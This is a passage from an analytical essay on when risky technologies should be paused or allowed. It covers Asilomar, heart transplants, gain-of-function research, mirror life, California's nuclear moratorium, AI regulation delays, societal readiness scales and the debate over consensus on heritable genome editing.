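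Both sets of critics can be right, because the scientists at Asilomar overestimated the hazard they concentrated on and neglected some of the others. In *Taking responsibility* (2025), Hurlbut argues that Asilomar's lasting legacy is the idea that scientists should govern themselves, more than any particular rule. If so, choosing which hazards to examine matters more than setting the size of the safety margin. Scientists can correct an excessive margin as new evidence comes in, but nobody collects evidence about a hazard that was left off the agenda.

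### Research that cannot stay in the laboratory

Airlines used to ban electronic devices during take-off and landing, in case the signals interfered with the aircraft. Manufacturers investigated by running aircraft through the same procedures on the ground without passengers. Guttinger (2017), in *Trust in Science*, uses this example to explain why Asilomar's strategy could work. The strategy is to build a contained space that separates research from use, then test inside it how dangerous the technology is.

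The strategy requires that containment hold and that the contained space allow the right experiments. Guttinger thinks recombinant DNA met the first condition. He is less sure about the second, because some scientists still doubt that contained studies can settle whether modified organisms are safe in the wild.

He then applies the strategy to editing human embryos, which several of the Asilomar scientists wanted to handle similarly. Containment is easy here, because an embryo cannot survive outside the laboratory unless a doctor implants it. Researchers can also use early embryos to measure how often the editing tool cuts the wrong piece of DNA, since these mistakes happen soon after the injection. But even an accurate edit may have unexpected effects that could appear at any age. To detect them, scientists would have to implant the embryo and follow the person through life, which the containment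 forbids.

Animal experiments help, but Guttinger points out that regulators don't accept them as the final test for new medicines, and don't accept greenhouse experiments as the final test for modified plants.

Guttinger has shown that laboratory work cannot finish the safety assessment of embryo editing, so scientists cannot keep a promise to wait until they fully understand the risks. He has not shown that nobody could ever responsibly edit an embryo, since every new drug also has a first human patient and medicine copes. But unlike an adult in a drug trial, the first person edited as an embryo could neither volunteer nor withdraw.

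### Heart transplants after 1968

Surgeons had practised heart transplantation on dogs for years, but they could not study it in humans without operating on patients. Christiaan Barnard performed the first human-to-human transplant in Cape Town in December 1967. His patient, Louis Washkansky, lived for 18 days. Teams around the world rushed to follow and carried out about a hundred transplants in 1968. Most patients died within months, usually because their immune systems attacked the new heart or because the drugs given to prevent this left them open to infection. By 1970 the annual number of transplants had fallen below twenty.

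The sociologist Renée Fox and the historian of science Judith Swazey called this kind of pause a "clinical moratorium". Doctors stop using an experimental treatment because too many patients are dying. They often stop under pressure from colleagues, and usually without any formal decision. Fox and Swazey had found an earlier example in surgery on the heart's mitral valve. Surgeons abandoned it in the late 1920s, after most of the first patients died, and resumed it in the 1940s.

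Norman Shumway's group at Stanford continued heart transplants during the pause, with a small number of carefully chosen patients. They learned to detect rejection early by taking tiny samples of heart muscle through a vein, which let them adjust the drugs before the heart failed. One-year survival among Stanford's patients rose from about one in five in 1968 to about two in three by the late 1970s. Cyclosporine, a drug that suppresses rejection but leaves more of the body's defences against infection intact, then raised it to around 80%. American regulators approved the drug in 1983, and hospitals that had given up transplants started again.

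Nobody had written down the condition for ending the pause, but everyone understood what it was. Surgeons could count how many patients were alive after a year and compare that with how many would have survived without a transplant. Not every team had to stop, because each operation endangered one patient who was already dying. A single group could keep working and produce the evidence that the rest were waiting for. The pause might have lasted much longer if Shumway had observed it.

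This worked because only the patient was at risk. An infectious organism would have exposed people who had not consented, and one careless team could have caused that harm even if all the others were careful.

### Viruses made more dangerous

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Most of it is harmless, but some experiments make a virus more deadly or help it spread. In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They wanted to know whether the virus could evolve this ability in nature. Critics feared the altered virus would escape from a laboratory and start a pandemic.

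In October 2014, the US government paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. Officials commissioned a study of the risks and benefits and asked a scientific advisory board for recommendations.

The hazard here is easy to name but very hard to measure. Researchers can count laboratory infections, but they cannot run repeated trials to learn how often one leads to a pandemic. They have to multiply several uncertain numbers: the chance that a worker becomes infected, the chance that the infection spreads, and the number of people it would kill. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, two public health researchers, estimated that a year of such work in one laboratory could kill between 2,000 and 1.4 million people on average. That average combines a small chance of disaster with an enormous death toll. Fouchier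 replied with an estimate many orders of magnitude lower.

More waiting would not have closed a gap of that size. When the government lifted the pause in December 2017, it did so by replacing the general question with a review of each project. Under the health department's framework, reviewers had to be satisfied that:

- independent experts considered the research scientifically sound;
- the virus was a credible source of a future human pandemic;
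- the potential benefits justified the risks;
- no safer method could answer the same question equally well;
- the researchers and their institution could do the work safely and respond quickly to an accident;
- the researchers would communicate the results responsibly;
- the funding arrangements allowed continued federal oversight;
- the work was ethically justifiable.

The requirement to look for a safer method is the most useful of these. Reviewers can apply it without knowing the probability of a pandemic, and if they find a safer way to get the same knowledge, they don't need to settle the argument over the numbers. Comparing benefits and risks is a much weaker test because it depends on estimates that the experts had failed to agree on. The framework also brought in the preparedness criterion by making the institution's competence part of the test.

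Few projects reached this review, and critics complained that agencies decided in private which ones to send. The White House issued a broader policy in May 2024, to take effect a year later. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to start, President Trump ordered a second pause, eleven years after the first. He told agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" while officials revised or replaced the policy, and gave the officials 120 days to do it. They missed that deadline.

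### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Chemists already make mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, but nobody has made a mirror organism.

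An international group of scientists warned in *Science* in December 2024 that nobody should try to make mirror bacteria. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants without provoking much of a response. The viruses and microbes that normally limit bacterial populations might also be unable to attack it. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025) describes the feared result as an invasive species that causes lethal infections in a large fraction of plant and animal species.

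The authors included people who had worked towards creating mirror life and changed their minds. They argued that scientists should not create mirror organisms, even with built-in biological safeguards, unless compelling evidence showed that mirror life wasn't extraordinarily dangerous. Such safeguards had ended the moratorium of 1974, but the Asilomar scientists were adding a gene or two to a familiar bacterium, and using a weakened strain made an escape much less likely to matter. With a mirror bacterium, the whole organism is the hazard, and once the method of building it was known, someone could leave out the safeguards.

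It is not clear where the compelling evidence would come from. Researchers can expose immune cells to mirror proteins and study how ordinary bacteria cope with mirror nutrients, and the results could make the danger look smaller or larger. But these experiments would not show how a complete, living mirror bacterium behaves in soil or in a lung, and making one to find out would create the organism people are worried about.

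There is still time to act, because mirror life is not yet technically feasible and some scientists estimate it is more than ten years away. *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that the people behind the warning believe nobody is now trying to create mirror bacteria. In terms of Collingridge's dilemma, this is the early stage, when a technology is easier to control. No company depends on mirror bacteria and no patient is waiting for them, so society would lose little by giving them up.

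By 2026, much official opinion had come to support the warning. ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026) reports that the World Health Organization published questions and answers in February explaining why mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy have said they will not fund such work. The US National Academies published *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the proceedings of a workshop on the subject.

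Most of this is advice or voluntary restraint. Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed starting with an international code of conduct and promises from scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for stronger government action. It expected that regulating the key enabling technologies would need more discussion. This is the hardest part, because restricting research at too early a stage would stop useful chemistry, while restricting it too late would leave only a short step to a living cell.

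The restraint also has to be almost universal, since one success anywhere could be enough to cause the harm. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* recommends that the United States work with scientific rivals, especially China, and argues against secrecy. In 1974, a small number of laboratories that mostly knew one another kept to a voluntary moratorium, but preventing mirror life would require similar discipline from people who are not yet in the field.

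### Four questions to ask about a hazard

In each of these cases the verdict depended on whether people could name the hazard, measure it on a small scale, confine it while measuring it, and reverse the damage if they were wrong.

| | Named | Measured on a small scale | Confined | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA in the laboratory | Yes | Yes, with weakened bacteria | Yes, for most experiments | Probably; the weakened bacteria die out |
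| Heart transplants | Yes | Yes, patient by patient | Yes, to the patient | Not for the patient, but surgeons can stop |
| Enhanced viruses | Yes | Only in animals and from accident records | Usually, but laboratories have accidents | No, once a pandemic begins |
| Mirror bacteria | Yes | Only in isolated parts | Doubtful | Probably not |

The last two questions matter most when the second has no good answer. If a mistake would stay small or could be undone, people can reasonably learn by trying. Otherwise they need strong evidence beforehand, which is often hardest to get for the hazards that are hardest to reverse. Gene drives, which spread an engineered gene through a wild population, have this problem too, because a small outdoor trial might not stay small.

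The four questions help less when a danger appears only at full scale, which can happen in two ways. One is that the harm is rare. Suppose a technology seriously harms a fraction *p* of its users, independently of one another. The chance that a trial of *n* people finds no serious harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, which is the highest rate of harm that remains reasonably plausible after such a result. A trial of 3,000 people with no serious harm is therefore compatible with a rate of one in 1,000. If ten million people then use the product, 10,000 of them could be seriously harmed.

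A larger trial can detect rare harms, but not harms that only widespread use creates. Planting modified maize across half a continent could favour insects that resist it, change which weedkillers farmers buy, and leave farmers dependent on a few seed companies, but a single test field would not show even a small version of these effects.

The Asilomar organisers saw part of this problem. They noted that molecular biologists generally didn't study how organisms survive and spread in nature, so somebody would have to arrange for them to work with ecologists and experts on infection before large-scale use began.

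## Whether institutions are prepared, and the scales that try to measure it

A nuclear power station can run safely for decades even if nobody has decided where its spent fuel will go. The preparedness criterion is meant for cases like this, where the device works but something around it is missing, such as a rule, infrastructure, trained staff or a defence against misuse. Improving the device rarely fills the gap, and its developer often can't fill it either, as when the gap is a national repository for reactor waste or chatbot training for a city's teachers.

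### California's nuclear law

California has applied a preparedness criterion to new nuclear power stations since 1976. Under the state code, as reproduced by LegalFix, the state's energy commission may not certify a new station until it finds that "there exists a demonstrated technology or means" of disposing of high-level nuclear waste, and that the federal government has approved it. The commission must then report to the legislature, where either house has 100 legislative days to reject the finding. *AB 2647* (2026), an analysis by the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications, lists two related conditions. The federal government must also approve a technology for reprocessing spent fuel, and the commission must determine that a new station will have enough interim storage.

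The law requires a demonstrated method of disposal, which is less than a working repository, but it doesn't define "demonstrated". It specifies who decides whether that requirement has been met and keeps the ban in place until then, but it sets no date for a review. It also exempts the Diablo Canyon and San Onofre stations, so California went on producing nuclear waste while the disposal problem remained unsolved.

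Pacific Gas & Electric, the company that owns Diablo Canyon, challenged the law. Only the federal government may regulate the radiation safety of nuclear power, so a state ban based on safety would have been invalid. In 1983 the US Supreme Court upheld the law on economic grounds. States may decide whether a power station is worth its cost, and nobody could estimate the cost of a nuclear station without knowing how its waste would be disposed of. The Court declined to investigate whether safety was the legislators' real motive. The ban's legal basis is therefore the lack of waste disposal infrastructure and the costs that might result.

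The condition has still not been met. Federal law required the government to begin accepting spent fuel by 1998, and Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the permanent site. But technical problems, lawsuits and licensing delays have held up the programme. The Senate committee reports that neither the state energy commission nor the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission has ever found that a demonstrated disposal technology exists.

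Legislators tried to change the law in 2026. Davis Vanguard (2026) reports that Assembly Bill 2647 would originally have exempted any reactor whose design the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had licensed. Days before the bill's first committee hearing, its supporters replaced the exemption with a study. A separate bill to exempt very small reactors failed in committee on 6 April, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1757* (2026). The legislature passed the study bill, and *Governor Newsom signs legislation to accelerate California’s fusion industry* (Governor of California, 2026) announced its signing on 30 September.

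The ban therefore stands, but the energy commission must now assess whether new stations could help California reach its goal of zero-carbon electricity by 2045. The version of the law that CalMatters summarises sets a deadline of 1 January 2028. The law also allows state agencies to evaluate nuclear power despite the ban, which had discouraged officials from studying what the state was giving up because of it. Lisa Calderon, who sponsored the law, told the Senate committee that the agencies needed this permission because the moratorium had led them to leave nuclear power out of their models in 2021, even though they accepted that it met the state's definition of clean energy.

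Both sides now argue mainly about issues other than spent fuel. Penn (2026), in *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power*, reports that lawmakers have become much less worried about spent fuel and more worried about missing the 2045 goal. Many opponents say that new reactors would cost too much compared with solar, wind and batteries. Solar, wind, hydropower and geothermal plants generated 70% of the state's electricity in 2025, up from about 49% in 2020. Some opponents still rely on the original condition. Haakon Williams, who runs the campaign group Committee to Bridge the Gap, said in a statement carried by Sierra Daily News, *Committee to Bridge the Gap Supports California Nuclear Moratorium*, that fifty years had brought the country "no closer" to a responsible solution. The Independent Institute, in *Ensuring Power Reliability in California* (2026), calls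 for repealing the ban outright.

Waste disposal was a reasonable worry in 1976, and it still is. But the condition is weak because California can't meet it itself, and the people who could meet it have no particular reason to hurry. The state could have tested the same economic worry by requiring each new station to set aside enough money for very long on-site storage. The amount would have been hard to estimate, but a company could at least have tried to comply.

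### Waiting for rules

In California, missing infrastructure holds back the technology. In the European Union, missing standards have held back the rules.

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. Companies were expected to show compliance mainly by following detailed technical standards, but the European standards bodies were late in writing them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties until the standards and other guidance were available. Under the proposal, the duties would apply by December 2027 at the latest for most high-risk uses, and by August 2028 for AI inside products already covered by other safety laws.

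A good argument for postponement is that companies can't easily follow a rule whose details nobody has settled, and guessing would be expensive for a small company. But the job-screening software stays on the market in the meantime, so applicants bear the risk of the delay. Companies also help write the standards, and some of them gain if the work is slow. The final dates help protect against this, because without them the duties could have been postponed for as long as California's reactors.

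In January 2026 Steve Padilla, a California state senator, introduced a bill for a four-year moratorium on making and selling toys with companion chatbots for children. He argued that safety rules for this technology were at an early stage and that a pause would give the state time to write them. A fixed period makes more sense here than for nuclear waste, because the state can write toy regulations without waiting for anyone else, though four years is still a guess about how long that will take.

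In September 2026 New York City banned elementary and middle school students from using generative AI, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all its students, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026). These restrictions apply only at school. The same chatbots remain legal, and a twelve-year-old can open one at home. A school ban can protect the work that students do in class, but it does little about homework, and it prepares nobody unless the district uses the time to train teachers and find out which uses help children learn. New York's ban also treats older students as readier than younger ones, a distinction that a single judgment about "society" would miss.

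### Adaptation and the time available for it

All of these cases involve holding something back. A society can also let the technology spread and work on everything around it. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given AI capability at a given level of use. For example, a society has adapted if the same number of people use the same model and do less damage. Restricting who may use the model may also reduce harm, but it doesn't count as adaptation because it changes the level of use.

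"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" divides adaptive measures into those that avoid a harmful use, those that defend against it and those that remedy its effects. Suppose criminals use AI to copy a person's voice and ask relatives for money. All three kinds of measure are possible without changing the voice software. A law that makes impersonation riskier could prevent some of the calls. A bank that checks unusual transfers through a second channel defends against the calls that still happen. A compensation scheme repays people who lose money anyway.

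Bernardi and colleagues also describe a cycle in which society identifies and assesses a risk, develops responses, and puts them into practice. They call the ability to keep doing this "resilience". This is a helpful change, because discussions of readiness tend to assume that a society is either prepared or unprepared on the day of release. A country with few defences may cope well if it can build them quickly, and even many existing defences may be of little use if they all address an earlier problem.

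Speed matters because AI capabilities tend to spread. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, argued in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls too fast for anyone to restrict it to a few groups for long. But the first models to reach that level are expensive, and few developers can make them. Toner calls the interval before the capability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer" and recommends using it to prepare. Anthropic tried to do this in 2026 by restricting the release of Claude Mythos Preview so that selected organisations could secure their software first.

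If work on defences starts when the capability first appears, and the defences take longer to put in place than the buffer lasts, people are exposed for the difference. With a buffer of 12 months and defences that take 18, the exposure lasts six months. People can shorten it by starting before the capability arrives, working faster, or slowing the capability's spread.

This is a more precise test than "is society ready?", but neither length is easy to know in advance. A company can patch its own website in a day, while a hospital may depend on equipment that its maker no longer updates. The buffer may also be shorter than it looks if a developer keeps a new capability secret for several months, since outsiders can't prepare for something they haven't heard of. Some capabilities may have no good defence, so a longer buffer would only postpone the harm.

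### Nine levels for a technology, nine for a society

A readiness scale is meant to turn judgements like these into a number. Most are modelled on NASA's technology readiness levels, which *Making Response-Ability* (2023) traces to the 1970s. Engineers use those levels to describe how far a technology has come from a basic idea towards routine operation. Innovation Fund Denmark, a public research funder, built a scale of societal readiness levels on the same pattern. Its definitions of the levels (Innovation Fund Denmark, 2019) are close to those in the right-hand column.

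| Level | Technology readiness (NASA) | Societal readiness (Denmark) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scientists observe the basic principles | The team identifies the problem and how ready society is |
| 2 | Engineers formulate a concept | The team proposes a solution, predicts its impact and identifies the people it concerns |
| 3 | Experiments support the concept | First tests with those people |
| 4 | Parts work in the laboratory | Pilot tests in a relevant setting confirm the problem |
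| 5 | Parts work in a relevant environment | The people concerned help to validate the solution |
| 6 | A prototype works in a relevant environment | A demonstration brings first feedback on impact |
| 7 | A prototype works in its operating environment | The team refines the solution and retests it if necessary |
| 8 | The finished system passes its tests | The solution and a plan for societal adaptation are complete |
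| 9 | The system has worked in real use | The solution has worked in a relevant environment |

Engineers reach a technology level by producing the test results it requires. European users have added commercial requirements at the top. In the guide that Aarhus University adapted from the European Commission, level 9 also means that the full production chain is in place and all materials are available. But *Making Response-Ability* cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which noted that technology levels don't measure whether organisations are ready to put an innovation into practice.

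The Danish scale is meant to help with that. Applicants for the fund's large grants choose a societal level for their project and justify it. Science|Business reports that the fund marks down applicants who don't understand the scale, and may turn down a project with a low level if the team has no plan for raising it. The fund expects a better plan from teams whose projects start lower.

René Damkjer, who runs the grant programme, said that some applicants treat the societal scale as "the TRL in disguise". They enter the same number on both scales and can't explain why. The applicants are partly at fault, but the scales do have the same number of steps and share much of their vocabulary.

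A deeper problem is that most of the Danish levels record only how much testing and consultation a project team has done. A team could reach level 9 with a product that works well in one Danish town, even if the country had no regulator able to inspect it and no plan for a serious failure. The "plan for societal adaptation" at level 8 comes closest to the preparedness criterion, but the definition doesn't specify what the plan must contain.

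### The lowest of four scores

The Dutch research organisation TNO has a broader scale, called the societal embeddedness level, which it first developed for energy technologies. *Bridging Social and Technical Sciences* (2022) sets out four dimensions:

- impact on the natural, built and social environment;
- involvement of the people and organisations affected;
- policy and regulations;
- market and financial resources.

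Each dimension has four levels: exploration, development, demonstration and deployment. An assessment begins with the technology's position on NASA's scale, which gives a reference level. A technology at NASA level 4 should be at societal level 2, and one at NASA level 9 should be at societal level 4. The assessors then check whether the technology has reached the milestones for the reference level in each dimension. If it has, they try the next level up, and if not, the level below. The overall result is the lowest of the four:

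overall level = min(environment, involvement, policy, market)

If a mature technology scores 4, 3, 1 and 3, its overall level is 1, and its gaps from the reference level of 4 are 0, 1, 3 and 1. The gaps are more useful than the overall level because they show where work is needed.

TNO tried this on underground carbon dioxide storage in Germany, Greece, Norway and the Netherlands. This was a sensible choice because a scale that measured only the technology would have missed the main obstacles to several projects. The European Union selected six projects in 2009 to demonstrate carbon capture and storage, and four were later cancelled, mainly over permits and political deadlock. Local opposition helped to end a project at Barendrecht in the Netherlands.

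The trial also exposed some difficulties. National assessments gave less detail than an assessment of one project in one place would, and were harder to link to NASA's levels. Desk research risked missing recent events. Researchers from different disciplines, languages and cultures interpreted the societal terms differently, which makes it much harder to compare a German score with a Greek one.

### Questions instead of a score

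Some researchers doubt that societal readiness should be expressed as a number. *The Societal Readiness Thinking Tool* (Bernstein, Nielsen and colleagues, 2022) presents a website with questions for researchers to answer at four stages of a project: design, data collection, analysis, and publication or launch. The questions cover public engagement, open access, science education, gender and ethics. At the design stage, for instance, a team has to consider who might be excluded from the project's benefits and whether it could still change the design if people objected. Most of the questions come early, when changes are easier to make.

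No one enforces the website's "gates" between stages, so a team can give poor answers, or none, and continue. By July 2021, users had registered 700 projects. About 200 of these seemed to be real and active, and their teams had answered an average of about six questions per project.

The TechEthos project's tool falls between the two approaches. Designers use it to assess themselves against ethical and social guidelines, and it then gives one of three levels of action that may still be needed. This at least shows people what to do next, but it relies on designers to notice the faults in their own product.

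### One reactor on three scales

Because of California's nuclear law, the scales can give very different ratings to a proposal to build a new power station there with a conventional water-cooled reactor.

The reactor is at level 9 on NASA's scale because utilities have run this type commercially for decades. An applicant could make a fair case for level 9 on the Danish scale too. Diablo Canyon has operated in California since 1985 and produced more than 8% of the state's electricity in 2025, so the solution has been proven in a relevant environment.

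The same proposal would score 1 out of 4 on TNO's scale. State law forbids the station, and officials have only just begun to study whether to keep the ban, which puts policy at the exploration stage. The lowest-scoring dimension determines the overall score, so good scores for environment or finance wouldn't raise it.

Diablo Canyon itself would score much better, because it has state permission to run until 2030 and a federal licence until 2045. The two stations could use almost the same equipment and be the same distance from a waste repository. They differ mainly in when someone asked to build them. TNO's scale measures real obstacles to the new station, but the ban produced the score, so a legislature that used the score to decide whether to lift the ban would be reasoning in a circle.

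### Rating whole countries

Other measures rate countries. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) introduced its AI Preparedness Index in *Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga and colleagues, 2024) and has published it for 174 economies. The index covers digital infrastructure, workers' skills and labour policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. The IMF rescales existing statistics and survey results to run from 0 to 1, then averages them. For 2023, Singapore scored highest at 0.80, followed by Denmark at 0.78 and the United States at 0.77. Advanced economies averaged 0.68, emerging economies 0.46 and low-income countries 0.32.

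A country that scored 0.9 on three dimensions and 0.1 on regulation would average 0.7, above the typical advanced economy, but it would get 0.1 under TNO's rule, which takes the lowest score. An average is better for comparing general capacity, but the minimum is better when one missing part can make the whole arrangement fail. That is probably the more common situation with a dangerous technology, since excellent broadband doesn't make up for having no one to investigate accidents.

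The index also has no pass mark. It can show that Denmark is better prepared than a poorer country, but not whether Denmark is prepared enough, which depends on what it will face. The same IMF study estimated that AI could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 26% in low-income countries, so the countries with the best scores also face the most disruption. Because the index mostly covers using AI productively and helping workers adjust, it would reveal little about how a country would handle an AI-assisted attack on its hospitals.

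UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology, published in 2023, examines each country in detail rather than ranking it against others. A team in each country answers numerical and open questions about law, society and culture, the economy, science and education, and technology and infrastructure, which lead to a report with recommendations. Dozens of countries have taken part. The reports can explain why a law isn't working, which an average score can't, but they are hard to compare across countries, and a government that commissions one has some influence over who does the work.

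### Acceptance and the capacity to cope

Many of these scales mix whether people will accept a technology with whether they could cope with its effects, although the two can move in opposite directions. Science|Business introduces the European scales as a way to assess how likely consumers are to accept a product. TNO's stated aim is to speed up the deployment of energy technologies, but its researchers also suggest that a bad result could persuade a team to abandon a project early.

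Public acceptance of a technology can be high where institutional capacity is low. For example, parents may happily buy chatbot toys, and children may love them, in a place where no agency tests what the toys tell a child. The reverse may be true of new nuclear reactors in California, which has experienced operators and regulators but many residents who don't want another plant.

*Making Response-Ability* argues that it is misleading to treat societal readiness as acceptance, because this turns every objection into a fault in the public. Its researchers worked with more than 250 people involved in transport policy in the north of England. In Manchester, protests halted a clean air zone after taxi drivers, delivery drivers and tradespeople objected that they would lose their livelihoods. If readiness means acceptance, Manchester wasn't ready, and the natural response would be a better publicity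 campaign. A scale of capacity would instead show that these workers lacked a way to comply and stay in business, which publicity could not have given them.

A scale of capacity would need evidence of how long it takes to notice a failure, whether somebody has the power and skill to stop it, and who pays for the damage, rather than the surveys and consultations used to measure acceptance. A regulator could test some of this by staging a recall of a faulty toy and timing it, much as hospitals practise for a major accident. Existing scales rarely require this kind of evidence.

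### Do the scores mean anything?

A useful scale should pass two tests. Independent assessors should give the same technology similar scores, and the scores should predict something that matters.

There is some evidence on the second test for NASA's scale. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2006 that development costs rose by an average of about 5% for weapons programmes that began development with mature technologies, and about 35% for those that began with immature ones. This is only a correlation, and managers who insist on mature technology may be more careful in other ways, but the gap is large.

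Nobody appears to have published either test for the societal scales. *Bridging Social and Technical Sciences* acknowledges that its researchers had not been able to measure whether an assessment affects a technology's deployment. When Science|Business spoke to the Danish fund, the first projects to use its scale were only just finishing, and Damkjer thought it would be interesting to look for a correlation with impact in three to five years. Bernstein and colleagues tested their questions in six focus groups with 38 participants and in six individual interviews. Most of the feedback was favourable, but the test measured whether users felt the tool helped them think, which they may feel even if it changes nothing.

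The first test would be cheap to run. Two teams would score the same set of projects without talking to each other, and someone would compare the results. Raw agreement can be flattering, so statisticians often use Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement to be expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If both teams rated 70% of projects "low" and 30% "high", they would agree on 58% of projects by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If they in fact agreed on 70%, kappa would be about 0.29, which is weak. Such a result wouldn't be surprising, since TNO's own colleagues interpreted the terms differently.

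It is harder to test whether a scale predicts how projects turn out, because using a good scale changes the outcome. If a low score leads a team to consult the neighbours and redesign its project, the project may succeed, and the score will look wrong. Researchers would have to compare projects that had similar scores but received different amounts of help, or score some projects and keep the results sealed until the projects ended. A funder with a few hundred applications a year could do this, but some teams would go without advice that might have helped them.

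## Whether the public consents

Heritable genome editing is the clearest case of a technology whose developers were told to wait for public agreement as well as proof of safety. Unlike a change to an egg, sperm or embryo, an edit to a patient's blood or liver cells affects only that patient. In 2023, American regulators approved their first treatment of that kind made with the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

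### How the condition changed

In December 2015 American, British and Chinese science academies held a summit on gene editing in Washington. In the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), the organisers opposed any clinical use of heritable editing until scientists had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". The consensus therefore had to concern a particular use. A society could accept editing to prevent a fatal childhood disease and still reject editing to choose a child's height.

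The organisers concluded that no proposed use met the conditions, partly because many countries banned the practice. They didn't explain how anyone would recognise a consensus. Later statements changed the consensus condition much more than the one about safety.

| | Verdict | What it required of the public or its representatives |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 summit | Irresponsible to proceed | Broad societal consensus on the proposed use |
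| 2018 summit | Irresponsible at this time | Attention to societal effects |
| 2023 summit | Unacceptable at this time | Legal approval and responsible governance |
| May 2025 call | Ten-year moratorium | Continued, inclusive dialogue |

Just before the second summit, in Hong Kong in 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. The organisers condemned the experiment in the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018). But they thought it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards clinical trials. Their criteria included independent oversight, a compelling medical need, no reasonable alternative and long-term follow-up. They expected public acceptance to vary between countries and no longer required a consensus.

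Critics accused He Jiankui of defying an international consensus, and several quoted the 2015 condition that the organisers had just left out. Françoise Baylis, who helped write that condition, pointed this out in *Human Genome Editing*, in Issues in Science and Technology. She also noted that the heads of three academies soon called for a broad scientific consensus instead, and wanted society to help agree on how to proceed rather than whether to proceed.

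The question had begun to shift before He's announcement. Baylis (2017), in *Human germline genome editing and broad societal consensus*, objected that a report from the US academies had already accepted heritable editing as treatment and left the public to discuss only enhancement. The public could hardly consent to heritable editing as treatment if it had no option to refuse it.

The organisers of the third summit partly returned to the earlier position. The Royal Society's *Statement from the Organising Committee of the Third International Summit* (2023) describes public debate as important for resolving "whether this technology should be used", but its minimum conditions are reasonable safety and effectiveness, legal approval, and rigorous oversight. A law is much easier to verify than a consensus, though a legislature can pass one by a single vote. According to Inf'OGM, campaigners from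 the coalition Stop Designer Babies complained that the summit had barely discussed the technology's values and social meaning.

In May 2025 three gene and cell therapy organisations called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable human genome editing. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) gives their reasons: nobody can yet make the technique safe, there is no compelling medical need for it, and the world lacks the rules and ethical agreement to proceed. They also feared that a premature attempt would damage the credibility of genetic medicine. Their members develop treatments for existing patients, so they know the science well and would suffer from a scandal. They proposed strengthening legal bans and denying money, academic rewards and equipment to anyone who went ahead anyway.

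In November 2025, the same organisations also asked for safety data from several generations of monkeys or other primates, in the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*. Macaques take four or five years to reach breeding age, so following edited animals through to their grandchildren would take most of the ten years.

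By August 2026, consensus was again a condition for lifting the moratorium. In *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, Smith and Hunt (2026) wanted the moratorium to last until society had reached a consensus and there were robust legal and ethical frameworks. Hunt runs the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine.

### Embryo editing in 2026

The early version of CRISPR cuts both strands of DNA, and embryos repair such cuts badly. Base editing changes a single DNA letter without cutting both strands. In June 2026 a team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University released a preprint on base editing in single-cell human embryos, none meant for pregnancy. According to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*, the team reported no large deletions, though most of the embryos were mosaics, with different DNA in different cells.

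Some news coverage was enthusiastic, but the Hastings Center's *Off Target* warned that publicity before peer review could make the technique look safer and more inevitable than it was. The warning was justified. The study, published in *Nature* in September, reported large deletions, though far fewer than with CRISPR. In some experiments the edit reached every cell, but unpredictable changes appeared elsewhere. Egli concluded in Columbia University's *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos* that it is "currently not possible" to use the method safely in patients.

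So the hazard criterion isn't met, and the scientist with some of the best evidence agrees. In 2026, a University of Cambridge team also used base editing to study how embryos develop. Its announcement said that clinical use would be illegal in Britain and would need broad public debate and support, as well as more safety testing.

Since about 2015, the US Congress has attached a short rider to each year's spending bill that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials with edited embryos. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) describes how supporters of embryo editing hope Congress will remove it. The ban lapses unless Congress renews it each year, and Congress doesn't have to consult the public before keeping or dropping it. Privately funded laboratory work continues under looser controls. Alexis Komor, a researcher quoted in Scientific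 American, thought a "gentleman's agreement" had restrained American academics and that Egli's team may have broken it. Egli disagreed that the work opened the way to enhancement.

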